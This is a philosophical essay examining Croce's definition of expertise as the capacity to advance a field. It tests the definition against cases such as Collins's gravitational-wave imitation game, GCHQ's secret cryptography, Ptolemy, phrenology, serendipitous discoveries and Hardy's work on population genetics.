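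Collins and Evans's best-known example of contributory expertise outside research concerns sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, where radioactive fallout settled on the pastures after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. The scientists who dealt with the fallout treated it as a problem about the half-lives of isotopes and their interactions with soil and vegetation. According to Collins and colleagues, this framing left out the farmers, who knew things that mattered for managing the contaminated flocks, whereas a question about the ecology of sheep farming on radioactive pastures would have included them. Collins and Evans add that the farmers did not need to be fluent in the language of radiation science, but the scientists needed interactional expertise in sheep farming to use what the farmers knew.

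The farmers could help to answer an open question although they had no research training or publications, so they seem to meet Croce's definition, at least in the domain of managing sheep on contaminated land. They knew about sheep before the reactor exploded, so on the ability reading they already had the capacity, and the accident gave them an occasion to use it. Equally skilled farmers in places that the fallout missed had it too. This reading seems to help a defender of Croce who wants to count practitioners as experts, but it also implies that nearly everyone has such a capacity, because almost any local knowledge could become useful in some emergency.

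Peer reviewers are harder to classify. Collins and colleagues regard them as mainly interactional experts who nevertheless clearly contribute to a field's technical work, and admit that they do not know where to draw the line. They suspect that the problem is "philosophically irritating" but has no serious practical consequences. It matters for Croce, however, because a reviewer may find a mistake in a proof she could never have written, and her correction improves what the field knows. If this counts as a contribution, someone can have the capacity to contribute without being able to do original research. If it doesn't, Croce needs to explain why finding a proof advances mathematics but discovering that a supposed proof fails does not.

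### A sociologist among physicists

Collins is his own main example of interactional expertise. In 1972 he began interviewing physicists who were searching for gravitational waves, faint ripples in space. For about ten years from the mid-1990s he attended nearly all their conferences and workshops. In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (2016), he says that he could not do a calculation, contribute to a paper or help build the apparatus, but could talk about the physics well enough to make reasonable technical judgements.

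Collins tested this in the mid-2000s. A gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, which Collins and a second physicist in the field answered by email. Nine other gravitational-wave physicists then read both sets of answers, with the names removed, and tried to identify Collins. Seven said they could not tell, and two picked Collins as the physicist.

The conditions favoured Collins. Collins and Evans report that the rules banned mathematical questions and personal ones, such as who had supervised the person's doctorate, and that the organisers edited out obvious signs of individual style. The result therefore shows that Collins had a good conceptual grasp of the field, but not that he could do physics. Collins quotes a report that the physicist Alan Sokal was struck by Collins's skill but thought that such understanding would not be enough for more ambitious sociological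 research.

Collins repeated the exercise in 2015, after several years of spending less time with the physicists, using eight new questions and more participants. He answered the questions himself, as did three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers or astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. The markers gave each answer between one and four points, so the highest possible total was 32. When four other gravitational-wave physicists marked the answers, the specialists averaged 27 points, Collins scored 25, the astronomers averaged 19 and the social scientists averaged 17.

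The astronomer who did best said he had relied partly on papers he had read as a member of peer-review and policy committees. One person's remark is weak evidence, but together with the astronomers' result it suggests that reviewing work in a specialism may leave someone well short of fluency in it.

The second test also shows how interactional expertise fades. One question was which sources of noise a detector would avoid by being underground. Collins thought the physicists had answered it wrongly, because he believed the main reason to go underground was to escape changes in gravity caused by wind altering the density of the air. That had been the accepted view a decade earlier, but researchers had since decided that tiny seismic ripples in the earth's surface mattered more. Collins says he could fill such gaps with a short conversation, but he found it harder to replace his knowledge of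 the people involved. When he looked through 104 emails about a possible detection, he roughly knew only 20 of the 45 writers, whereas a few years earlier he would have known about 40. He often could not judge how seriously to take emails from people he did not know.

If Collins was an expert in gravitational-wave physics at his best, he is a real, healthy person who is a counterexample to the claim that experts must be able to advance their field. Croce could fairly deny that Collins was an expert, because a person who cannot do a calculation lacks a large part of what physicists know, and the tests did not cover that part. The case is a bigger problem for the view that experts need only understand a field well enough to answer questions about it, since Collins could answer many such questions and still does not seem to be an expert.

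Collins may also have been more able to contribute than he appears. In 2000 he argued with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to build gravitational-wave detectors four kilometres long. Barish maintained that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise to the required level and that the greater length of the new detectors would provide the rest of the sensitivity needed. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which the large detectors would need in order to have enough light. It had not. Collins then asked whether the new configuration could introduce new noise, and Barish replied, "Of course", though he dismissed this as a technical rather than a fundamental problem. The objection was not wholly Collins's own, since he was drawing on the views of a disaffected LIGO scientist, but he knew which questions to ask to press it.

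### Must a contributory expert advance the field?

It can be hard to say where interactional expertise ends. In a 2014 paper, the philosopher Mads Goddiksen asked whether someone who only talks to specialists becomes a contributory expert if his suggestion helps them solve a problem. Goddiksen also pointed out that a chemist or a master's student could do useful work in a physics laboratory without being a fully competent researcher there, so taking part in some of a field's practices is not enough for contributory expertise. He proposed that contributory experts must be able to make contributions that advance the field or, alternatively, that would entitle them to authorship of scientific papers. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte (2015) summarise and answer his criticism in *Bringing tacit knowledge back to contributory and interactional expertise*.

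Reyes-Galindo and Duarte reject the first proposal, which would bring Collins and Evans close to Croce. They point out that philosophers have long disagreed about what scientific progress is, and they argue that Goddiksen has confused having expertise with benefiting a field. For Collins and Evans, expertise is mastery of a field's tacit knowledge, which its members share without having put it into words, and people acquire it by spending time among those members. Scientists on opposite sides of a controversy often say that their opponents are harming the field, even though those opponents have great expertise.

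This is a good reason not to make actual progress a condition of expertise. It has less force against Croce's view, which requires only the capacity to advance a field, because a scientist who has backed the wrong theory may still have that capacity. But Reyes-Galindo and Duarte suggest a requirement that Croce's list of research virtues omits. They say that people who have not been socialised into a scientific community find it almost impossible to contribute to it, and that the harder they try, the more likely its members are to treat them as cranks. If so, a technically gifted and intellectually virtuous person might still lack the capacity to advance a field because she has never learned from its members which problems matter.

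Reyes-Galindo and Duarte find the authorship proposal more promising. Duarte studied laboratories that reconstruct past climates, where technicians wash sediment cores and prepare samples for analysis. They can do this without understanding the theory, and it did not earn them authorship. Interpreting the data requires knowledge of the earth's history and of how the climate changes, and only contributions that drew on this knowledge led to authorship. But Reyes-Galindo and Duarte concede that this test might also admit managers of large projects, whose expertise is mainly interactional. Authorship also depends on local conventions about credit, so it is at best a rough sign of who can contribute.

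### Publishing and contributing

Someone can publish without contributing anything. In 1996 the physicist Joe Weber published a paper claiming a correlation between gamma-ray bursts and the gravitational waves he believed he had detected years before. When Collins asked gravitational-wave scientists what they thought of it, he found that he was the only one who had read it. Weber had lost so much credibility that they ignored the paper, although it looked respectable to outsiders.

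People can also make discoveries and never publish them. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, showed that two people could in principle exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. Ellis had no practical method, but his colleague Clifford Cocks found one in 1973, based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. In 1974 Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a key over an open line. GCHQ did not disclose this work until 1997. Meanwhile, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976, and a year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised the RSA system, which is essentially Cocks's method.

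On the ability reading, the three men were almost certainly experts before then. They had already answered open questions in cryptography, and only official secrecy stopped them from making their answers public. This is a clearer case of a masked ability than Grundmann's stroke patient, because the obstacle was entirely external.

Whether GCHQ's cryptographers had advanced the field before their work was made public in 1997 depends on whose knowledge makes up the field. They knew more in 1974 than they had in 1969, and they built on one another's results much as researchers do in public. Cocks, for example, solved a problem that Ellis had posed. This was progress within a closed community. A cryptographer who proved the same results and showed them to no one would not have advanced even a closed community's knowledge.

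Public cryptography gained nothing from the GCHQ work in those years, and Diffie and Hellman had to rediscover the idea. When the work was disclosed in 1997, others had been using these methods for two decades, so the disclosure changed the field's history but not its techniques. If "the field" means public knowledge, Cocks's discovery never advanced it, although the same discovery by Rivest, Shamir and Adleman did. It seems best to say that the GCHQ researchers advanced their own agency's cryptography but not public cryptography.

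Ellis's case also reveals a flaw in Croce's wording. Most cryptographers in 1970 took it for granted that people could not communicate secretly without sharing a key. Few besides Ellis had thought to ask whether they could, so the question he answered was hardly under dispute. If experts had to be able to settle "questions under dispute", his answer would not count in his favour, so Croce should also allow for questions that a field would want answered once someone had raised them.

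## Experts in fields that have stopped advancing

Even if Croce allows for questions that nobody has yet raised, his definition makes expertise depend partly on the state of the field. A scholar can have every talent that research requires and still be unable to advance her subject because nobody can make any further progress in it.

Fields fail to advance for different reasons. Researchers may have answered every important question, or they may lack the evidence, instruments or money to answer those that remain. Some fields rest on a theory that researchers later abandon, and others never had anything to discover. Whether Croce's definition gives a plausible result depends on the reason.

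### Fields with nothing left to discover

Eder and Brössel raise the problem for any account that requires experts to be able to reach new results. Their example is an expert on the writings of the Roman emperors, for whom existing knowledge matters more than the ability to discover anything further. They also suggest a reply. If someone found an unknown manuscript, scholars would need to work out who wrote it, and an expert who knew the emperors' vocabulary and the events of their reigns could probably help. She therefore still has the general ability to contribute, as a retired chemist does without a laboratory.

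This reply works for the emperors because the field is not finished. Claudius, for example, wrote a history of the Etruscans that is now lost, and classicists would learn a great deal if a copy turned up. Even so, the reply may not cover a scholar who knows Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations* and the commentaries on it extremely well but has no talent for attributing anonymous texts.

The reply fails completely for a field in which no new question can arise. Ross (2020), in *How Intellectual Communities Progress*, writes that a research community's work is done once it has settled the complete answer to every question in its subject. Large fields probably never reach that point, because answers lead to finer questions. In one of Ross's examples, once researchers had established that Neanderthals controlled fire, they could ask whether Neanderthals made it or only took it from natural fires.

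Researchers can finish a small field, however. In Connect Four, two players take turns dropping discs into a grid, each trying to line up four. In 1988 James Allen and Victor Allis independently proved that the player who moves first can always win, and a computer can now calculate the outcome of any position. Suppose someone can look at nearly any position, say who will win with best play and explain why. She seems to be an expert on who wins from which position, but there are no open questions left about that. A larger board would raise new questions, but they would belong to a different game.

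A defender of Croce could say that she could have contributed before 1988. That may be false, because she may have learned everything from the published solution, and understanding a solution takes less originality than finding one. If Croce says instead that finished fields have no experts, he has to accept that Allen and Allis lost their expertise on the game by solving it, which is hard to believe.

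A better defence is that experts can keep the knowledge in a finished field from being lost. Ross points out that communities can go backwards as well as forwards. He imagines Professor Plum publishing a study of how far male Highland midges range in search of food. Plum dies, everyone who read the paper dies or forgets it, and another biologist later finds and uses the result. Ross thinks the community did not go backwards in the meantime, because it could still look up the answer. But a stored result is useful only while someone can understand it, and in a difficult field that takes experts. If Croce counted preserving knowledge as a contribution, finished fields could have experts, but he would also have to count as experts good teachers who never have an original idea, whom his definition excludes.

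### Fields that lack evidence

In other fields, researchers know what they want to find out but have no way to do it. In 1908 archaeologists at Phaistos, in Crete, found a clay disc stamped with about 240 signs in an unknown script. Many people have proposed readings, but nobody can confirm any of them, because the text is too short and no other text is known for certain to use the script.

A specialist on the disc would probably make progress if archaeologists found more texts in the same script, so the reply about the new manuscript applies to her too. Her case is easier than the Connect Four player's, because the question already exists and only the evidence is missing. But the imagined evidence must leave her with work that depends on what she already knows, a limit much like the one on devices that help disabled scholars. If archaeologists found the same text with a complete Greek translation,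 any competent reader of Greek could say what the disc means, but this would not show that all these readers had already been experts on it.

She can also contribute now, by showing that a proposed reading is wrong. Whether the reading is right is a question in dispute, so she meets Croce's condition if she answers it correctly. Ross is unsure whether a community makes progress merely by giving up a false belief. But he counts gaining evidence for the right answer as progress, and the specialist may provide such evidence when she explains what is wrong with a reading.

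Fields that lack instruments or money are usually less of a problem for Croce's definition. Physicists tried for decades before they first detected gravitational waves in 2015, but in the meantime they could improve their detectors. Ross counts the invention of instruments such as the telescope as progress because of the knowledge people gained from them. If a laboratory merely loses its funding, its researchers still have their abilities, but the lack of money masks them.

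### Ptolemy and the meaning of progress

Ptolemy, who worked in Alexandria in the second century, believed that the earth stood still and explained the motions of the planets by combinations of circles. Astronomers abandoned his system long ago, and nobody could advance astronomy today by refining it. But Grundmann counts Ptolemy as an expert in his own time. For Croce to agree, Ptolemy must have been able to advance astronomy then. He could predict roughly where Mars would appear on a given night, but he was wrong about what Mars moves around. Whether he could advance astronomy therefore depends on what counts as progress.

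Stuart and Winters, in *Learning Curves in Orbit*, distinguish four main accounts of scientific progress, based on truth, knowledge, understanding and problem-solving. On the truth-based account, science progresses when its theories get closer to the truth, even if they are still false. In their example, the world's population is about eight billion, so the claim that it is nine billion is false but closer to the truth than the true but uninformative claim that it is less than 100 billion. Ptolemy's system could likewise have been an advance on less accurate ones. Croce's phrase "true answers", taken literally, includes the uninformative claim about population but excludes the one that is closer to the truth.

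Alexander Bird's knowledge-based account also requires scientists to have good grounds for what they believe, so reaching a true claim by an unreliable method is not progress. Ptolemy had good grounds for his predictions, so he could add to what people knew about where the planets would appear, though not about how the solar system is arranged.

Ptolemy does worst on the account based on understanding, which Finnur Dellsén defends. On this view, science progresses when scientists gain a better grasp of accurate and comprehensive models of how things in a system depend on one another. Planets sometimes seem to move backwards across the sky because the Earth is moving too, but Ptolemy explained this by adding circles to the planets' own motion.

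Thomas Kuhn and Larry Laudan defended the problem-solving account, which holds that a research community progresses when it solves a significant problem or comes to regard an unsolved one as insignificant. Both held that this can happen under a false theory, so Ptolemy counts as having made progress. Critics object that research traditions differ on which problems are significant, which makes it hard to say whether astronomy progressed when it replaced Ptolemy's system. Stuart and Winters, who interviewed 25 people in space research about their work with AI, suggest a related view that scientific progress is improvement in scientific abilities. Ptolemy also qualifies on this view, because he improved astronomers' ability to predict.

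Ross is neutral between the accounts based on truth, knowledge and understanding, but argues that a community can progress before it has settled a question. He holds that progress depends on what the community has achieved, not on how many of its members know the answer. If a scientist measured the boiling point of mercury again today, science would not progress, even if a few scientists had the figure wrong. But Ross thinks astronomy progressed in 1610, when Galileo published telescopic evidence that the moon has mountains and craters. Many scholars rejected the evidence, so the community did not yet believe the right answer. However, it had begun to consider an important question, gained evidence and become more confident in the right answer. Ross argues that each of these is enough for partial progress.

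Croce mentions only answers, so on his wording, someone who is superb at gathering evidence but usually draws the wrong conclusions from it might not be an expert. Ptolemy shows why that would be a mistake. He left a catalogue of more than a thousand stars, and in 1718 Edmond Halley compared ancient positions with recent ones and found that some stars had moved. Ptolemy's observations helped astronomers more than 1,500 years later, even though he wrongly believed that the earth was at the center of the universe. Croce could easily allow for this by counting true answers as one of several ways to contribute.

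### Newton and the "shoulders of giants" problem

Watson points out that Copernicus, Kepler and Newton seem to be obvious experts, although physicists now think that many of their beliefs were false. Croce notes that Watson calls this the "shoulders of giants" problem, and discusses it as an objection to Goldman's requirement that experts have a substantial number of true beliefs.

Watson argues that Newton could not have been an expert in his day if he would not be one now. The truths of physics have not changed, so if Newton had too few true beliefs to meet the minimum today, he had too few then. Calling him an expert because he agreed with other experts would make expertise rest on opinion. Eder and Brössel report that Watson has also suggested a minimum that changes over time, which Newton would have met. A supporter of this idea has to explain what sets the minimum in each period. If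 it is set by what the leading figures of the time believed, expertise again rests on opinion.

Goldman answers that there is a fact about who has enough true beliefs, even though it may be hard to find out who does. Croce accepts this for the sake of argument. Goldman's answer addresses the worry that people cannot recognise experts, but not the worry that Newton himself might fail the test.

Newton more easily counts as an expert on Croce's definition, which concerns what he could add to a field and not how many of his beliefs were true. He showed that sunlight is a mixture of colours. He proved that if a planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, the force on it must weaken with the square of its distance from the sun. These are true answers to questions that others were asking. But his theory of gravity is only a very good approximation to Einstein's. If answers have to be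 exactly true, Newton may have been an expert on light and on the mathematics of orbits but not on gravity, which is absurd. Croce can avoid this by adopting the truth-based account of progress, since Newton brought physics much closer to the truth. Croce may need this account for today's physicists too, because their theories may also turn out to be approximations.

### Phrenology, alchemy and astrology

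Newton also spent years on alchemy, but it is much less clear that he was an expert in it. Some fields try to explain or exploit connections that do not exist. Franz Joseph Gall, the physician who founded phrenology around 1800, claimed he could read people's characters from the shapes of their skulls. Grundmann says Gall, unlike Ptolemy, was never an expert, because nobody can competently judge personality in this way. Grundmann defines expertise relative to a time but also requires a minimum level of competence.

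Croce's definition gives the same result. If no bump on the skull reveals a talent for music, Gall could not have discovered which one does, however many skulls he examined. Oddly, though, Croce's wording might count Pierre Flourens as an expert in phrenology but not Gall. Flourens, a French physiologist who experimented on animals' brains and wrote a book against phrenology, could correctly answer the disputed question of whether skulls reveal character at all, which they do not. It is more natural to call Flourens an expert on the brain. Gall may have been one too, since he was a skilled anatomist and his idea that different parts of the brain have different functions was broadly right.

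Gall is a harder case for the problem-solving account of progress. Phrenologists found solutions that satisfied them to problems they considered significant, so phrenology progressed by their own standards. As Stuart and Winters describe it, Yafeng Shan's revised account avoids this result by counting only problems that people define and solve in repeatable ways, and whose solutions suggest reliable methods for similar problems. Ptolemy's predictions seem to pass this test, but Gall's skull readings do not.

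Collins (2018), in *Are experts right or are they members of expert groups?*, takes the opposite view from Grundmann. He treats expertise as socialisation into a specialist group, whether or not the group is right, so alchemists were experts and astrologers still are. Wearing brown shoes is not an expertise, because nobody has to learn it from a group. Gall is an awkward case for this account, because he invented the practice that his followers learned.

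Collins argues that if experts have to be right, analysts must take sides in scientific disputes before they can say who the experts are. Economists, for example, argue fiercely about how well econometric models predict unemployment and inflation, but Collins can call the modellers experts without settling that argument. His view also allows for experts in finished and stalled fields, as long as people still learn them from one another.

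This approach is reasonable for a sociologist describing a community, but it does not help an employer decide whether to let a phrenologist choose her staff. Watson warns that without an objective basis for expertise, climate sceptics could claim the same authority as climate scientists. It seems best to say that phrenologists were experts on the doctrines and techniques of phrenology, and that this did not make them experts on character.

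### Are there experts in philosophy?

The main post in *Isn't that what Wittgenstein and Quine were saying?*, a LessWrong discussion, draws a similar distinction about philosophers. It argues that only fields with an established body of knowledge can have experts, and that once people understand a philosophical topic, it becomes part of another subject, such as physics or economics. On this view, philosophers can know the arguments about consciousness very well, but nobody is an expert on consciousness itself. This is almost the reverse of Croce's view that a field needs open questions to have experts.

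One commenter replied that expertise can mean mastering skills instead of a body of knowledge. Another, a physicist, said that someone who knew everything about a solved philosophical problem, including how it was solved, could still be called an expert on it. That seems right, and the same can naturally be said of Connect Four, but it does not show that anyone is an expert on the problems philosophers have not yet solved.

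Licon (2012) argues in *Sceptical Thoughts on Philosophical Expertise* that philosophers are not experts on the major questions they have disagreed about since Plato, which are nearly all of them. He reasons that experts are generally reliable about their subject, and that people who are reliable about the same subject should generally agree. If 19 of 20 calculators always agree and one gives different answers, that one is probably faulty. Licon grants that philosophers are experts on one another's positions, the history of philosophy and the analysis of concepts.

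This argument shows at most that philosophers as a group are unreliable. If half of them think free will is compatible with determinism and half think it is not, one half is wrong, but some members of the other half may be reliable. Galileo was still an expert even though other scholars rejected his evidence. Licon allows for temporary disagreements of this kind and objects only to persistent ones. Persistent disagreement gives laypeople a good reason not to defer to either side, but there may still be experts they cannot identify.

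Several philosophers also argue that philosophical training is unlikely to produce much expertise because it lacks direct feedback. They infer this from research, discussed in Bach's *Why the Empirical Study of Non-Philosophical Expertise Does Not Undermine the Status...*, showing that experts outperform novices in chess and weather forecasting but generally not in financial advice or long-term political forecasting. The research attributes the difference to feedback, since chess players and weather forecasters learn directly whether they were right. Bach rejects the inference. Egler and Ross (2018), in *Philosophical expertise under the microscope*, consider experiments in which irrelevant factors influenced people's intuitions. They argue that philosophers' expertise partly justifies relying on intuitions in philosophy.

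Philosophers can also defend themselves with Ross's account of progress, on which they can advance their subject without reaching agreement, by asking better questions, finding evidence for correct theories and becoming more confident in those theories. Ross admits that the extent of their progress is unclear, because nobody can be sure which theories are correct. But philosophers have settled some smaller questions. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described people who have justified true beliefs that do not seem to be knowledge, and most philosophers now accept that knowledge requires something more. They still disagree about what else it requires, but Gettier made a contribution by Croce's standard.

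## People who advance a field by accident

Croce's definition also implies that anyone with the capacity to advance a field is an expert in it. But many non-experts have advanced a field at least once. In 1947 a doctor named Gay gave a new antihistamine to a patient with hives. The patient later mentioned that, for the first time, the trip to the doctor's office had not caused dizziness or nausea. The drug, Dramamine, became a remedy for motion sickness. The patient's remark added to what pharmacologists knew, but nobody would call the patient an expert in pharmacology.

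This story comes from *Serendipity* (Yaqub, 2017), which collects examples of lucky discoveries from the papers of the sociologist Robert Merton and elsewhere. Merton suspected that many such anecdotes were exaggerated or untrue, and Yaqub required only that they be plausible. A philosophical counterexample needs only to be possible, so a plausible story is enough here.

Yaqub sorts lucky discoveries by what people were looking for and what they found. In Walpolian serendipity, people working on one problem solve a different one. In Mertonian serendipity, they solve the problem they were working on, but by an unexpected route. Charles Goodyear had spent a decade trying to make rubber withstand heat when he accidentally let a mixture of rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove. In Bushian serendipity, people with no particular problem in mind solve one that already exists. In Stephanian serendipity,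 they find something that proves useful only later. The chemist Benedictus dropped a flask in 1903, noticed that a film inside held the broken pieces together, and only afterwards learned how often flying glass injured people in car accidents.

These categories describe what a discoverer aimed to do and what resulted, so they do not settle whether the discoverer was an expert. It is more useful to ask which part of the discovery was luck.

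### Noise in a radio antenna

In 1963 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson began preparing an antenna at Bell Laboratories in New Jersey for radio astronomy. Wilson hoped to measure a faint halo of radio waves around our galaxy, as he explains in *The Cosmic Microwave Background Radiation* (1978). The halo should have been too weak to detect at a wavelength of 7.35 centimetres, so a measurement there would test the equipment. Radio astronomers express the strength of such signals as a temperature. Penzias and Wilson expected about 3.3 kelvin, with 2.3 from the atmosphere and 1 from the antenna's walls and the ground, but they measured about 7.5.

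Penzias and Wilson spent almost a year looking for the cause of the noise in their antenna. They pointed it at New York City, removed a pair of pigeons and cleaned up their droppings, and put aluminium tape over the riveted joints. Then Penzias mentioned the noise to another physicist, Bernard Burke, who had heard about theoretical work by Robert Dicke's group at Princeton. The group had worked out that radiation from a hot early universe should still fill space, and was building an experiment to detect the radiation that Penzias and Wilson had already found.

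Little of this success was luck. Another Bell engineer, E. A. Ohm, had found an excess of 3.3 kelvin with the same antenna in 1961, but it was smaller than his experimental error and attracted little attention. Penzias and Wilson could be more confident because Penzias had built a reference source cooled by liquid helium and Wilson had built a switch for comparing it with the antenna. The comparison showed that the extra noise came from the antenna or from beyond it.

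Yaqub counts the discovery of the cosmic microwave background as serendipitous because Penzias and Wilson did not know that physicists had predicted the radiation. Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman had published an estimate of its temperature, 5 kelvin, in 1949. If Penzias and Wilson had read it, they could have made the same measurement with the same equipment, and nobody would have called the result an accident. Whether a discovery is serendipitous can therefore depend on what the discoverers happen to have read, which has little to do with their ability.

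Penzias and Wilson were experts in radio astronomy on any reasonable account, but less clearly experts in cosmology, the field that gained most from their work. They left the theory of the early universe out of their paper because they had not worked on it.

### A schoolteacher's question

Hanny van Arkel, a Dutch schoolteacher, was one of more than 100,000 volunteers who classified galaxies by shape for Galaxy Zoo, an online astronomy project. In 2007, while looking at a spiral galaxy, she noticed a strange object beside it. According to *Galaxy Zoo* (2011), an overview of the project, she was the first volunteer to ask what the object was, though not the first to see it.

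Professional astronomers worked out the answer. In *Galaxy Zoo* (2009), Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues describe observations with several ground-based telescopes and the Swift satellite that revealed a cloud of highly ionised gas with no obvious source of energy. They argued that the cloud was probably a light echo, still illuminated by light from a quasar (an extremely bright source powered by a black hole) that had been at the centre of the galaxy but had faded within the past 100,000 years. The find also prompted a systematic search that turned up more than forty similar clouds (*Ideas for Citizen Science in Astronomy*, 2014).

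Van Arkel was lucky to come across the right image, but other volunteers had the same luck and did nothing with it. She was curious, and curiosity is on Croce's list of research virtues. She might well have spotted other odd objects, so she probably had a modest general ability to bring things to astronomers' attention. Croce can still deny that she was an expert, because she asked a question and did not answer one. But Ptolemy's case suggested that Croce should also count contributions other than true answers, and on Ross's account, getting astronomers to consider an important question is such a contribution. If Croce broadens his definition to include it, he needs another reason to exclude van Arkel.

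Van Arkel is the fourth of 20 authors on the paper that announced the discovery. She also co-authored *The History and Environment of a Faded Quasar* (Keel, Lintott and colleagues, 2012), a later study that used the Hubble telescope. If authorship were enough for expertise, as Goddiksen's second proposal suggests, she would be an expert on quasars.

Volunteers who only classified galaxies did not need luck to contribute. Lintott and colleagues report that the combined classifications were about as accurate as those of professionals and covered roughly ten times as many objects. A careful volunteer could therefore reliably add a little to astronomy every evening. Croce can reply that these classifications, like a pathologist's diagnoses, do not settle any disputed question. Some volunteers also did their own research on the "Green Peas", a class of galaxies that look green in the survey's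 images. They have a stronger claim to some expertise than van Arkel does, although her discovery is more famous.

### A hobbyist's tile

David Smith, a tiling enthusiast from Yorkshire, made a discovery that owed much more to skill. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether a single shape could cover an infinite plane without gaps, but never in a pattern that repeats. They call such a shape an aperiodic monotile. In November 2022 Smith found one, a 13-sided figure now called the hat, and emailed a drawing of it to the computer scientist Craig Kaplan.

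*Planar aperiodic tile sets* (2023) reports that Smith was tinkering with shapes to see what visually interesting tilings he could make. If so, the discovery was roughly Bushian, since he solved a famous problem without setting out to. But he was deliberately exploring how shapes tile, and he knew what to look for. *An aperiodic monotile* (Smith, Myers and colleagues, 2023) explains that he worked largely by hand, with some help from a puzzle-solving program. He found no obstacle to building large patches of hats, but he could not find a cluster of them that repeated to fill the plane.

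His co-authors' software confirmed that this combination was extraordinary. If the hat could not tile the plane, at least 16 complete rings of copies could still surround one hat. The previous record for a shape that does not tile was six. If it did tile periodically, the simplest repeating pattern would need at least 64 classes of tile, and the previous record was ten. Smith and Kaplan then studied computer-generated patches to work out the structure of the tilings, and the four authors proved that the hat was aperiodic.

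Finding the hat took some luck, because nobody has a theory of where to look for such shapes. *The Path to Aperiodic Monotiles* (Kaplan, 2025) reports that a later search of 500 billion polykites, the family of shapes that includes the hat, found nothing else unusual except one close relative of the hat. Someone choosing among them at random would almost certainly have missed the hat. But it consists of only eight kites, so a patient person working through the smaller shapes would eventually have drawn it, though noticing that it was special was harder.

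Smith also found the hat's relative, the turtle, and later noticed the potential of a shape the team had set aside, which led to the Spectre, a shape that tiles aperiodically without mirror images. The shapes are closely related and the first discovery made the others easier, so the three successes were not independent. They are still good evidence that he had ability and was not merely lucky. He may not have been able to prove the result alone, but it seems right to call him an expert at exploring tilings, even though he was an amateur. His case therefore supports Croce's definition, which does not require credentials.

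### Success that manifests competence

In *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007), the philosopher Ernest Sosa draws a distinction that helps describe the difference between Smith and the patient with hives. An archer's shot is accurate if it hits the target and adroit if it manifests the archer's skill. A shot can be both and still succeed by luck, as when one gust of wind blows a well-aimed arrow off course and another blows it back. Sosa calls a shot apt only if it is accurate because it is adroit.

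Many discoveries combine luck with competence. Barry Marshall had failed for months to grow a bacterium from patients with gastritis, because his laboratory discarded the culture plates after two days. Over Easter someone left the plates in the incubator for five days, and the bacteria grew. Samantha Copeland, a philosopher who studies serendipity, complains that most accounts of discovery either place the important steps entirely in the mind or concentrate on what happens after the chance event. She thinks philosophers should study how chance and wisdom work together. Marshall's case supports her, since his discovery required both the accidental extra incubation and the knowledge to recognize what had grown.

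On the ability reading, one lucky discovery does not make anyone an expert. The patient with hives is not an expert, because the patient could not have gone on to discover uses for other drugs. On the record reading, a contribution is enough, so the patient became an expert in pharmacology by making one remark. Croce comments that Shyler's discoveries are enough to make her an expert in chemistry. If he applied that standard to everyone, the patient would count as an expert too.

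Supporters of the record reading can avoid this by counting only apt contributions, but they also have to specify which competence a contribution must manifest. Van Arkel noticed the object because she was observant, and the patient competently reported how the journey had felt, but neither success manifested competence in the field that benefited. The same is true of some contributions that involve hardly any luck.

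### Mathematicians who help other fields

Grundmann says that mathematicians have advanced biology, psychology and economics from outside. He names none of them, but G. H. Hardy is a good example. In 1908 biologists disagreed about whether a dominant trait should become more common over time simply because it is dominant. The geneticist Reginald Punnett brought the problem to Hardy, who solved it with simple algebra.

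Suppose a gene has two forms, A and a, with frequencies *p* and *q*, where *p* + *q* = 1. In a large population that mates at random, and in which neither form affects survival or fertility, the next generation will have the combinations AA, Aa and aa in the proportions *p*², 2*pq* and *q*². People with AA always pass on A, and people with Aa pass it on half the time, so the new frequency of A is *p*² + *pq* = *p*(*p* + *q*) = *p*. Because the frequency stays the same, dominance alone does not make a trait spread. The German doctor Wilhelm Weinberg reached this result independently, and the Hardy–Weinberg law is now a foundation of population genetics. Hardy wrote in *Science* that he was reluctant to intrude on matters "of which I have no expert knowledge".

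Hardy could have solved many similar problems if biologists had brought them to him, so his success came from a general ability to help rather than from luck. He also gave a true answer to a disputed question, as Croce requires. If Hardy was right that he was no expert in biology, the capacity to advance a field is not sufficient for expertise in it.

Croce could reply that Hardy was an expert in a narrower domain, such as mathematical genetics. A reply of this kind is plausible for a mathematician who has spent years modelling epidemics and can answer many different questions about them. It is less plausible for Hardy, since mathematical genetics barely existed in 1908 and he had solved one problem in it. If a defender of the definition may invent a new domain for each contribution, no counterexample is possible and we cannot use the definition to identify experts. It is more natural to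 say that Hardy was an expert in mathematics and that biology benefited from his expertise.

Another reply is that only the team had the capacity. Punnett could not resolve the dispute without Hardy, who might never have heard of it if Punnett had not told him. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann supplied most of the mathematics and Oskar Morgenstern much of the economics. But most researchers now depend on collaborators. Smith needed help to prove that the hat was aperiodic, and Penzias and Wilson learned from researchers at Princeton what they had found. If depending on other people meant that an individual lacked the capacity to contribute, very few individuals would be experts under Croce's definition.

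The most promising reply is that an expert must advance a field through an understanding of that field. Punnett could have explained in an afternoon all the biology Hardy needed. Hardy understood one question, but he did not know how it connected to the rest of genetics or which other questions mattered. In Sosa's terms, his answer was apt, but the competence it manifested was mathematical. This requirement also excludes van Arkel and the patient with hives, while Curie and Shyler still qualify.

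Croce says that the capacity to advance a field involves a solid grasp of its past problems and open questions. Hardy's case suggests that this is false, because he had the capacity without the grasp. Croce would therefore have to make understanding part of the functional definition, rather than just something people need in order to fulfil the function. It would then be harder for him to explain why a teacher or an injured scholar who has the understanding, but cannot do research, is not an expert. The change would also exclude Ramanujan if Grundmann is right that he lacked understanding.

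### Instrument makers and funders

Many people advance a field by giving researchers what they need. Penzias and Wilson used an antenna that A. B. Crawford and his colleagues had built to receive signals bounced off the Echo satellite. Another group at Bell Labs, led by H. E. D. Scovil, built the amplifiers, which added less noise than any others in the world. Without such equipment, Penzias and Wilson could not have discovered the cosmic microwave background. Crawford and Scovil were experts in microwave engineering, but they did not need to know anything about the early universe to build the equipment.

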